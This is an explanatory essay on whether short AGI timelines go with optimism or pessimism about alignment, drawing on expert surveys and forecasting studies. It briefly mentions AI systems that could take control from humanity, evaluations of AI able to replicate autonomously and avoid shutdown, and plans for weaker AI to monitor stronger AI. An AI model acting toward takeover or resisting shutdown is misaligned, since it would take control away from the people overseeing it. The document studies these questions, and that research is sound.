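# Short AI timelines and optimism about alignment: how the two beliefs are related and whether they can be separated

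## What do the two beliefs claim, and in what ways could they be linked?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human work at least as well as people can. Researchers, company heads and forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and about alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The worry behind alignment research is that a system that is more capable than people and pursues something its makers never intended could permanently take control from humanity or kill everyone.

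Short AI timelines could be a reason for either pessimism or optimism about alignment. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 might conclude that nobody will have time to make it safe, or might reason that AGI so soon would have to come from methods already in use, which have so far produced fairly manageable systems. Whether short timelines go with optimism depends on exactly what each belief claims, and people usually state both rather loosely.

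### Timelines

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. People usually report only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, which doesn't show how widely the distribution is spread. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known people with short timelines. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". His most likely year is 2028, but he sees only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord's own median, for a somewhat different threshold, is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. The two distributions overlap considerably, which is easy to miss if one is called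 "short" and the other "long".

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Ord recounts that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people with "long" timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30. By 2026, many people in the "long" camp were saying 10 or 20 years. One convention that still works despite this change is to call a timeline short if the person holding it thinks AGI is more likely than not within about ten years of the time they are speaking. Ord's 2026 estimate of twelve years falls just outside this definition.

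Timelines also depend on the threshold being forecast. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), with 59 respondents from a meeting of people who work on existential risk, defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. One respondent remarked that counting only computer jobs would bring their dates forward by one to three years, because robots would be the bottleneck. Two people can therefore give dates that far apart just because they define AGI differently. Ord chooses his threshold with alignment in mind, as roughly the point at which AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned. This is vague, as a commenter complained to him, but it is the deadline that alignment work has to meet. A more precise milestone would require a further forecast of how it relates to that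 deadline.

### Three meanings of optimism

"I'm optimistic about alignment" can mean that the problem is not very difficult, that developers will probably solve it before they need to, or that the speaker has a low p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Someone can believe that alignment needs about fifty years of research at roughly the present level of effort and have no opinion on when AGI will arrive. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, arrives at roughly that figure. He guesses that there would have been a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) had appeared in 2022, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. If progress is linear, the work takes about fifty years. He calls the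 numbers very uncertain, and they rest on little more than judgement, but they illustrate how difficulty is separate from timing. The work would be barely under way if superintelligence came in 2030 and finished years earlier if it came in 2080, even though alignment is equally difficult in both cases.

Optimism about alignment ordinarily means believing that developers will probably align AGI well enough, and soon enough, to avoid catastrophe. The chance that they succeed is the chance that D, the years of work alignment requires, is smaller than T, the years until AGI. A view about difficulty is a view about D and a timeline is a view about T, so nobody can estimate this chance without at least an implicit timeline. D is not entirely fixed, since, as McAleese notes, the pace of work also depends on how many researchers there are and whether they solve the easy problems first.

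A low p(doom) also reflects beliefs about timing, among other things. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that the term does more harm than good, partly because it covers so many questions. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI, or shortly after superintelligence. People who disagree over the number may actually disagree over whether large language models can become AGI, which is a question about timelines, not about how hard alignment is. A commenter on King's post adds that "doom" is itself ambiguous, and imagines two people who both think disempowerment is very likely and extinction much less so. One gives a p(doom) of 90% and the other 5%, so they wrongly conclude that they disagree.

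Solving alignment would not guarantee a low p(doom) either. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders*, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources devoted to scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, for example to build a permanent authoritarian state. The AI in such a scenario may do exactly what its users intend, so someone who expects that outcome can report a high p(doom) even if they think alignment is easy. P(doom) can also be low for someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless but trusts governments to stop AGI from being built.

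### Risk by a deadline

One identity ties timelines to p(doom). Let P(t) be a person's probability that AGI arrives in year t, and let R(t) be their probability of catastrophe if it arrives in that year. Then, for a deadline Y:

p(doom by Y) = the sum, over all years t up to Y, of P(t) × R(t)

The values of R(t) for each year make up the person's risk curve. The formula counts only catastrophes that AGI causes, and it assumes that any such catastrophe follows AGI quickly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that this assumption fits older scenarios, in which AI goes from human level to overwhelming power almost at once, better than the more varied ones people now consider. For a slow catastrophe, R(t) has to mean the chance that it happens before Y.

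For example, Kokotajlo's timeline, as Ord reads it, gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The risk figures below are arbitrary and not Kokotajlo's.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Flat risk | Adds to p(doom) | Falling risk | Adds to p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 40% | 11.2 points | 50% | 14.0 points |
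| 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 40% | 14.0 points | 40% | 14.0 points |
| 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 40% | 5.2 points | 30% | 3.9 points |
| Later | 24% | 40% | 9.6 points | 20% | 4.8 points |
| Total | 100% | | 40.0% | | 36.7% |

With no deadline, the person with the falling curve looks more optimistic, giving a 36.7% chance of catastrophe from AGI against the other person's 40%. But for catastrophe from AGI that arrives before January 2033, the same person looks more pessimistic, at 28% against 25.2%.

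The same arithmetic produces a deadline effect. Two people might both put the risk of catastrophe at 40% whenever AGI arrives, but one thinks there is a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and the other 50%. Asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100, they would answer 38% and 20%. The second person sounds more optimistic about alignment but is only more sceptical that AGI will arrive by then. An earlier deadline widens the gap between their answers. If they put the chance of AGI before 2040 at 75% and 10%, their answers for 2040 would be 30% and 4%. A commenter on King's post describes people who think that current language models will not lead to AGI but that actual AGI will be hard to align. They may give a high p(doom) before 2100 and a low one before 2030.

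How much the effect matters in a group depends on how much probability its members place after the deadline, which their medians do not show. A deadline of 2100 may therefore matter even in the *Survey of AI safety leaders*, where the medians for AGI ran from 2027 to 2045. A commenter there cites Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for superintelligence, which has a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2195. Even someone known for short timelines thus places more than a tenth of his probability for superintelligence after 2100.

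To fix this, another commenter on King's post proposes splitting p(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. This removes only the deadline effect. The probability of doom given AGI is still an average of the risk curve, weighted by the person's own timeline, so two people who share the same falling curve will report different averages if one of them expects AGI sooner. To compare their views on alignment itself, one has to ask both about the same arrival date.

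### Four kinds of link

Neither belief logically entails the other. Someone who believes AGI will arrive by 2030 can consistently hold any view about how hard alignment is. The only logical constraint is the trivial one that a person certain AGI will not arrive before 2100 must assign zero probability to AGI causing a catastrophe before then. Any substantial link has to come from further beliefs about the world.

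The link may be causal, with the date of AGI changing the outcome. McAleese's one point per year is a causal claim, since on his numbers a ten-year delay would, all else equal, cut the risk from superintelligence by about ten points. But he also worries that a delay would let cheap computing power accumulate (a hardware overhang), so that more groups, some with no money for safety staff, could build superintelligence. The difficulty of alignment could also affect the date. If early systems proved hard to control, developers might hold them back, and AGI would come later.

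The link could also be evidential, meaning that the date is a clue to what kind of AI has arrived and in what kind of world. Patients who leave hospital after one night tend to be less ill than those who stay a month, but sending a patient home early doesn't cure them. Ord expects AI that transforms the world in 2028 to come from much the same companies and technologies as exist in 2026, whereas by 2035 the core technologies may well have changed. If today's methods happen to be easy to align, an early date is a reason for optimism. Ord is less optimistic about an early date, because he would bet that an arrival within two years meant a laboratory had recklessly set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

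A thought experiment separates the causal link from the evidential one. Suppose a treaty halts all work on AI capabilities for ten years while alignment research continues, and developers then resume with the same methods. If extra time itself lowers the risk, the treaty reduces it. If a later date is reassuring only because it suggests a safer kind of AI, the treaty leaves the risk unchanged, because a delay imposed by treaty is not evidence about what kind of AI developers will build.

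Finally, people may adopt the two beliefs together for social or psychological reasons, even where neither supports the other. King reports that some people use a high p(doom) as a signal of belonging. Selection can also link the beliefs within a group without anyone changing their mind. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders* observes that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, so a survey of such leaders will miss most people with that view.

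### Across people and within one person

In a survey, each respondent gives one date for AGI and one risk estimate, and the correlation measures whether people who give earlier dates also tend to give higher risks. A person's risk curve instead shows how their own estimate would change if they learned that AGI was coming in 2030 rather than 2050. The correlation across respondents and the dependence within one person's view can have opposite signs.

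Suppose Anna expects AGI around 2030 and puts the risk at 15% if it comes then and 5% if it comes in 2050. Ben expects it around 2050 and puts the risk at 50% if it comes in 2030 and 40% if it comes in 2050. Both believe that twenty more years would cut the risk by ten percentage points. But if a survey asked each of them for a single risk estimate, Anna would say about 15% and Ben about 40%, so the person with the shorter timeline would be the more optimistic. A reader might wrongly infer from this correlation that they think delay makes AGI more dangerous. The *Survey of AI safety leaders* found a weak correlation of −0.25 between AGI dates and risk estimates, which calls for the same caution because any of the links above, or the deadline effect alone, could have produced it.

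Since logic forbids none of them, all four combinations of the two beliefs are open to a consistent person.

| | Optimistic about alignment | Pessimistic about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | AGI is close, and present methods with steady improvement will be enough to keep it doing what people intend. | AGI is close, and it will arrive well before anyone has solved a problem that needs much longer. |
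| Long timelines | AGI is decades away, which leaves time to learn how to align it or to build it in some safer way. | AGI is decades away, but the problem is so hard, or developers so careless, that the extra decades will not suffice. |

A person's place in this grid can depend on which sense of optimism is meant. Someone who thinks that AGI is fifty years away and that alignment needs forty years of hard work is pessimistic about how difficult alignment is but optimistic that it will be solved in time. If they came to expect AGI in thirty years instead, they would be pessimistic in both senses, even though their estimate of the work alignment needs had not changed.

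## Do people who expect AGI sooner also expect worse outcomes?

Among people who work on existential risk, those who expect AGI sooner tend to give somewhat higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the link is weak and the evidence for it comes from one small survey. Surveys of AI researchers in general show no consistent link. Forecasters who disagree enormously about the risk have given almost identical probabilities that very capable AI will arrive by 2100.

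### People who work on existential risk

The most direct evidence comes from the *Survey of AI safety leaders*, in which people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks of catastrophe. The respondents attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026 they gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI and their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answers were 2033 and 25%, and the correlation between the year and the probability was −0.25.

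Squaring the correlation shows that a straight line can predict only about 6% of the variation in people's risk estimates from the dates they gave, so someone's date is a poor guide to their risk estimate. The sample is also small, at 59 people. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.48 to +0.01, so the data are compatible with a moderately strong link and, only just, with no link.

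The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of around four years. If so, a correlation of this size means that the average risk estimate falls by roughly 1.5 points for each year that AGI is further away (0.25 × 24 ÷ 4). The estimates of two attendees who expected AGI in 2031 and 2036 would then differ by 7 or 8 points on average. Even attendees who agreed on the year would typically differ by more than 20 points.

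Nobody at the summit gave a median later than 2045, so the survey can't show what people who expect AGI in 2060 or 2080 think about the risk. A narrow range of dates usually weakens a correlation, so a more varied sample might show a stronger one. But the 2100 deadline in the risk question would produce a slight negative correlation even if everyone had the same views on alignment.

The risk question also covers much more than alignment, and its wording does not mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to cause and put most of their probability on the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around.

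The survey's organisers also asked a question closer to alignment, which was whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The overall average leaned slightly towards fewer, at −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2, almost entirely because of the later group.

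The question was about where extra resources should go, so the answers don't establish that people with short timelines are more worried about alignment, although perhaps they are. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and someone who expects it in 2030 may think alignment is equally hard, but the person who expects it later may still want to fund more neglected things first. One respondent explained that all the risks listed deserved much more support and that their answers reflected which seemed most neglected. A commenter also suspected that some respondents took the question to mean that the whole field should grow, while others divided up a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another.

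The same commenter's more basic objection was that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, recommended memos by some of the most central people in that circle, and then polled the attendees. The commenter guessed that the circle represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that the event did select for certain views, but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading them. Another commenter listed five schools of thought about AI risk, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause and people around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

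It is hard to say how including the people missing from the survey would change the correlation. Adding more people who expect AGI within a few years and think it will probably go well would weaken it and might reverse it, while adding more academics who expect AGI late and consider extinction far-fetched would strengthen it. The correlation of −0.25 is therefore best read as describing the people who answered, not everyone who has thought seriously about AI risk.

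### AI researchers at large

The largest surveys on both questions come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. The respondents have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, and most of them do not work on safety. Their timelines are usually for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than the one in the Summit survey, which was 90% of roles.

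The main risk question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Unlike the question at the summit, it has no deadline, so the deadline effect does not apply.

In *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022), Jeffrey Heninger, then writing for AI Impacts, looked for correlations between individual researchers' answers in the 2022 edition of the survey. He suspected that people concerned with AI safety answer many separate questions from one overall sense of doom. He spot-checked three pairs of questions, and none looked correlated to him. Only one pair directly compared timelines with catastrophe, using the probability of human-level AI within ten years and the probability that humans go extinct because they lose control of it. The other two compared timelines with whether technological progress speeds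 up tenfold, and whether AI becomes vastly smarter than people, in the two years after human-level AI arrives.

Heninger's analysis is weak evidence against a link because it reported no coefficients, and a correlation of −0.25 is hard to see in a scatter plot. Few researchers in 2022 are likely to have given human-level AI a high probability within ten years, so answers about timelines probably varied little. Computing the correlation would have been far more informative. If all of the roughly 700 respondents had answered both questions, the margin of error would have been about ±0.07, easily small enough to distinguish −0.25 from zero.

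Heninger concluded little from the result. He wasn't sure whether it meant that machine-learning researchers had several detailed models of the future or lacked even a simple one. He also thought these were probably the wrong data for testing his suspicion, which was about safety researchers.

A different approach is to ask what happened to the risk estimates when researchers' timelines changed. They have changed a great deal:

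| Edition | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median risk of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 700, from two venues | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778, from six venues | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580, from six venues | 2042 | 10% |

DailyAI reported that the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only fourteen months apart. (Some accounts give the 2022 date as 2059.) The median risk estimate stayed at 5%, though we would have expected it to rise if expecting AGI sooner made researchers more worried. On a separate question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

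The comparison has a weakness, because AI Impacts did not survey the same population twice. It drew respondents from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, and the newcomers may have been less worried than the original group all along. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions were almost the same, but that does not correct for the change in respondents. Researchers who took part in 2022 may have become more worried as their predicted dates came closer, and the answers from the new venues may have hidden the change.

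Still, a strong link would have been difficult to hide completely. On the rough slope from the Summit survey, dates 13 years earlier would go with risk estimates about 20 points higher, but the estimates did not rise by anywhere near that much. The slope describes differences between people, so one person's risk estimate need not follow it when their timeline changes, and the 2023 results suggest that it is a poor guide to how a field will react to faster progress.

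The next edition had the opposite result. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042 and the median risk doubled from 5% to 10%. The venues were the same six as in 2023, so this comparison is cleaner than the previous one.

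The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion moved, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, gives the 2023 mean. Many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of them change their answer. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In the 2024 edition, the figure for three wordings combined was 51%, which is at the top of the earlier range and not far outside what a different mix of questions could have produced.

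Other answers also shifted only modestly. AI Impacts asked respondents what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and Portfolio reports that the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. But in 2024, 34% of researchers wanted faster progress and 34% wanted slower progress, even though the field as a whole now expected HLMI within 18 years.

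The extinction figures also don't measure researchers' views on alignment alone. When AI Impacts asked about worries for the next thirty years, 46% rated a powerful AI with badly set goals as a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI that makes it easier to spread false information and 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Someone who worries mainly about propaganda might reasonably expect more harm from earlier AI without thinking alignment is any harder.

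Low response rates make all these trends difficult to interpret. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the venues used to find participants. These researchers see the most capable systems most closely, and if they combine the two beliefs in an unusual way, the surveys will miss it. A two-point rise in the mean is also small enough that a change in who replied could account for all of it.

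Sorting researchers into those with short and long timelines is also difficult because their answers depend heavily on how AI Impacts asks the question. In 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap between two such similar-sounding milestones. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that, at least in that edition, different participants answered the two questions, so no researcher had to reconcile them.

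If people's answers are this unstable, a survey can understate a real link, because random error in two measurements pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Suppose half of the variation in researchers' dates is noise, meaning they might have given quite different dates on another day, and the same is true of their risk estimates. A correlation of −0.5 between their underlying beliefs would then appear in the survey as −0.25. The same applies to the Summit survey, although its respondents have presumably thought about both questions for longer and may give steadier answers.

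Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey results, which had led to headlines about researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. If a question's wording raises everyone's estimate by the same amount, the estimates will be too high, but their correlation with timelines won't change. The wording would distort the correlation only if it affected people with short timelines differently from people with long ones.

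The data needed for a proper test is public. AI Impacts released the anonymised responses to its 2023 survey, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces Tom Adamczewski's open-source code for analysing them. More than 1,300 people answered the main extinction question, over twenty times as many as took the Summit survey. A careful analysis would handle the two timeline questions separately, since their dates aren't comparable. It should also compare ranks instead of raw years, because otherwise a few researchers who expect HLMI in the year 3000 could dominate the result.

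Of the two populations, the one with the earlier median date was clearly more worried. Summit attendees had a median date of 2033 and a median risk of 25%, while AI researchers had 2042 and 10%, though the definitions differed and the answers came 14 months apart. Pooling the two groups could produce a negative correlation between date and risk even if there was none within either group.

Groups can differ greatly in their risk estimates for reasons unrelated to timelines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked attendees of a Harvard event on the subject a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The study attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who are already worried are more likely to attend. Selection can also affect timeline estimates.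 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Such researchers probably expect HLMI earlier than others do.

### Forecasters who disagree about the risk

Researchers can test the link in reverse, by taking people who disagree about the risk and checking whether they also disagree about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has done this in two projects.

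The first was a tournament that FRI ran from June to October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century was 0.4%, and the AI specialists thought it was much more likely. Yet the two groups often agreed about how AI would develop in the short term. They spent months exchanging arguments, with incentives to be persuasive, but neither group changed the other's views much.

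FRI then ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts, whom staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. An existential catastrophe, for this study, meant either human extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity stayed below a million people, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. These were the median forecasts on the questions that bear most on timelines and alignment:

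| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Agreed theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to most definitions of AGI. The two groups gave almost the same chance of it by 2100. Dividing each group's risk by its chance of powerful AI gives a rough estimate of the risk if powerful AI arrives. This is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. The concerned group's figure is about 170 times higher both before and after the division, so disagreement about whether powerful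 AI will arrive this century doesn't explain the gap.

The groups could still have disagreed about when in the century powerful AI would arrive, since a 90% chance by 2100 is compatible with a median of 2035 or 2070. But a few decades probably can't account for a 170-fold difference. If each extra decade halved the risk, a 35-year delay would cut it by a factor of about 11. The sceptics must therefore have had other reasons for thinking powerful AI so much less dangerous.

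The groups did disagree about the timing of a later milestone. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, meaning that it would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. By this measure, the group with much shorter timelines also expects much worse outcomes.

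But answers to the displacement question also depend on how optimistic people are about control. Someone who thinks people will keep AI under control for centuries will give a late date, even if they expect AI to outperform humans at nearly everything within twenty years. Some sceptics did give reasons related to AI's abilities, arguing that AI would need strong physical capabilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage, or that a "long tail" of tasks would continue to need humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists the long gap between the sceptics' dates for powerful AI and for displacement as a topic for further research.

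One sceptic's low estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 depended mostly on timing. This participant expected AGI or superintelligence to take longer than the concerned group thought, with further delays before it became misaligned and before it could kill everyone. They said their view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. An optimist about alignment could give the same low estimate for a different reason, that the AI would never become misaligned.

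The sceptics' conditional forecasts fit this explanation. Their median risk was 0.1%, and it would fall to 0.05% if worldwide corporate investment in AI dropped to a quarter of its 2021 level or less by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the fall to the sceptics' greater confidence that seriously threatening AI would not exist by 2100 if development slowed. So even these forecasters associated slower AI with less risk, but largely because it might delay the danger until after 2100. An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower their median only to 0.09%.

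Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. If there were one, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would not change. The sceptics' low estimates evidently didn't depend on alignment being solved, at least in that form. Many of them thought that killing every human would be very difficult for any AI, which someone could believe while thinking that alignment is hopeless. Many also doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, which is a kind of optimism about alignment because it implies that the problem may never become serious.

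The study also tested whether settling arguments about near-term progress would narrow the gap between the groups' risk estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would have this effect. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities mattered even less. For example, more than half of the participants in each group considered it irrelevant to AI risk whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030.

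Participants could therefore learn that AI was advancing faster than they had thought without changing their minds much about the danger. This makes it less likely that the disagreement came from different expectations about near-term progress. Longer-term timelines may still play a role. Rosenberg and colleagues name the time until AI far surpasses humans in all relevant domains as one of four key drivers of the disagreement. The others are how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond.

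Over a thousand years the groups look much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for at least one very bad outcome. Part of the convergence comes from a broader question, so it does not necessarily mean that the groups disagree mainly about when disaster will strike. The very bad outcomes included a 50% fall in the human population and very low average well-being, neither of which would count as an existential catastrophe. The sceptics may still have thought extinction very unlikely over the whole period.

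The results show that people can disagree greatly about risk without disagreeing as much about whether AGI will arrive this century. But only 22 people took part, and FRI chose them because they disagreed about the risk, so the results can't show how common it is to agree on dates and disagree on risk, or how the two beliefs correlate among ordinary forecasters.

FRI has since set up a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which makes regular forecasts about AI progress. Its members disagree widely about how fast that progress will be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. This range of views would make the panel a good place to test whether people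 who expect AGI sooner also expect worse outcomes. The test would need the same experts' estimates of both when AGI will arrive and how likely catastrophe is.

It would also need direct questions about timing. FRI asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that "rapid" AI progress was the scenario that best fitted 2030, and the average answer was 23%. FRI first reported this as a simple probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. An expert's forecast of what colleagues will say is a poor measure of that expert's own timeline.

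Faster AI progress can make people less worried if it draws attention to the risk. By the end of the adversarial study, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 was also a reason to expect AGI sooner. If AI researchers reacted similarly, that would help explain why their median estimate of the risk did not rise between 2022 and 2023, even though their predicted dates moved 13 years closer.

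## Does having less time make alignment less likely to succeed?

Having less time lowers the estimated chance of success for anyone unsure whether alignment needs a few years of research or several decades, but it barely changes the estimate of someone confident that the job is tiny or enormous. The size of the effect also depends on how much early research is worth compared with research done just before AGI, and on whether AI systems can advance alignment research faster than they bring AGI closer.

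To isolate the causal effect of having less time, we can assume that developers build the same kind of AI with the same methods, whether it arrives early or late.

### How much research fits before AGI

In the simplest model, alignment is a job of unknown length that developers have to finish by the time AGI arrives. Suppose someone thinks the job has a 30% chance of taking 2 years, a 40% chance of taking 10 and a 30% chance of taking 40. If AGI is 3 years away, developers will finish in time only if the job takes 2 years, so the chance of success is 30%. If AGI is 15 years away, they will also finish in time if the job takes 10 years, so the chance rises to 70%.

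In this model, an extra year raises the chance of success by the probability that researchers would finish the job in that year. The job has only three possible lengths, so the chance rises in jumps. Delaying AGI from 3 years away to 9 doesn't raise the chance at all, but a tenth year adds 40 percentage points.

In a smoother version, the job takes somewhere between 1 and 64 years, with an equal chance of falling in each doubling (1 to 2 years, 2 to 4, and so on). There are six doublings, so each doubling of the available time adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time. Going from 2 years to 4 helps as much as going from 16 to 32. For someone this uncertain, an extra year therefore helps more when less time is left. It adds about 10 points with two years left, but only about 1 point with twenty.

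People with firmer views about difficulty have less reason to care about the date:

| Belief about the work alignment needs | Success if AGI is 3 years away | Success if AGI is 15 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Probably tiny: 1 year (90%), 10 years (5%), 40 years (5%) | 90% | 95% |
| Very uncertain: 2 years (30%), 10 years (40%), 40 years (30%) | 30% | 70% |
| Probably enormous: 2 years (5%), 10 years (5%), 100 years (90%) | 5% | 10% |

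The people in the top and bottom rows disagree almost completely about alignment, yet twelve more years would change each one's risk estimate by only five points. If many survey respondents hold views like these, their timelines and risk estimates may be only weakly correlated, even though they all agree that more time helps.

### What the extra years would buy

The model measures time in years, but progress on alignment depends on how much research is done, and a growing field does more each year. The field was still small in 2023, when the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were roughly 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on AI capabilities.

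Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how the date of AGI should affect people's priorities, reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If the alignment field grew by 20% a year, it would do about 20 times as much research in 15 years as in 3, compared with 5 times as much if its size stayed constant. The true advantage of the extra time is probably smaller, because some research has to happen in sequence and newcomers may contribute less than earlier researchers.

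Forethought thinks the risk of an AI takeover is quite likely lower if AGI comes later, though it calls its note rough and is not very confident in its conclusions. With a later AGI, it expects a larger alignment field and eight to eighteen more years of progress in subjects such as mathematics, philosophy and cybersecurity, some of which could help with alignment. Governments and other institutions would also have more time to notice the problem and start spending money on it.

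Forethought's other main reason is that takeoff would probably be slower. The most workable plans for preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect important computers from attack. If capabilities increase very quickly, the trusted systems soon fall too far behind to do these jobs well.

But extra time mostly wouldn't cause a slower takeoff. One of Forethought's reasons for expecting one is that if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will come later and progress beyond it will also be slower. A treaty that postponed AGI by ten years wouldn't make AI research any harder, so it would give people the larger field and the extra knowledge but not necessarily the slower takeoff.

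Developers may also use their time less carefully when they think AGI is near. Forethought expects AI capabilities to rise rapidly if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, which would make it more likely that one company or government gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A lead of a few months would then be worth more, so developers would give up more by spending those months on safety tests. But racing also brings AGI forward, so some of the association between early AGI and carelessness would remain even if having less time had no effect itself.

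Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who then worked at OpenAI, argued online in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that nobody knows whether alignment is harder than building powerful AI. A commenter replied that even people who think alignment might be easy would probably lose their optimism if they knew AGI was less than two years away. The commenter added that more people seemed confident that AGI was very close than seemed confident that anyone would solve alignment very soon.

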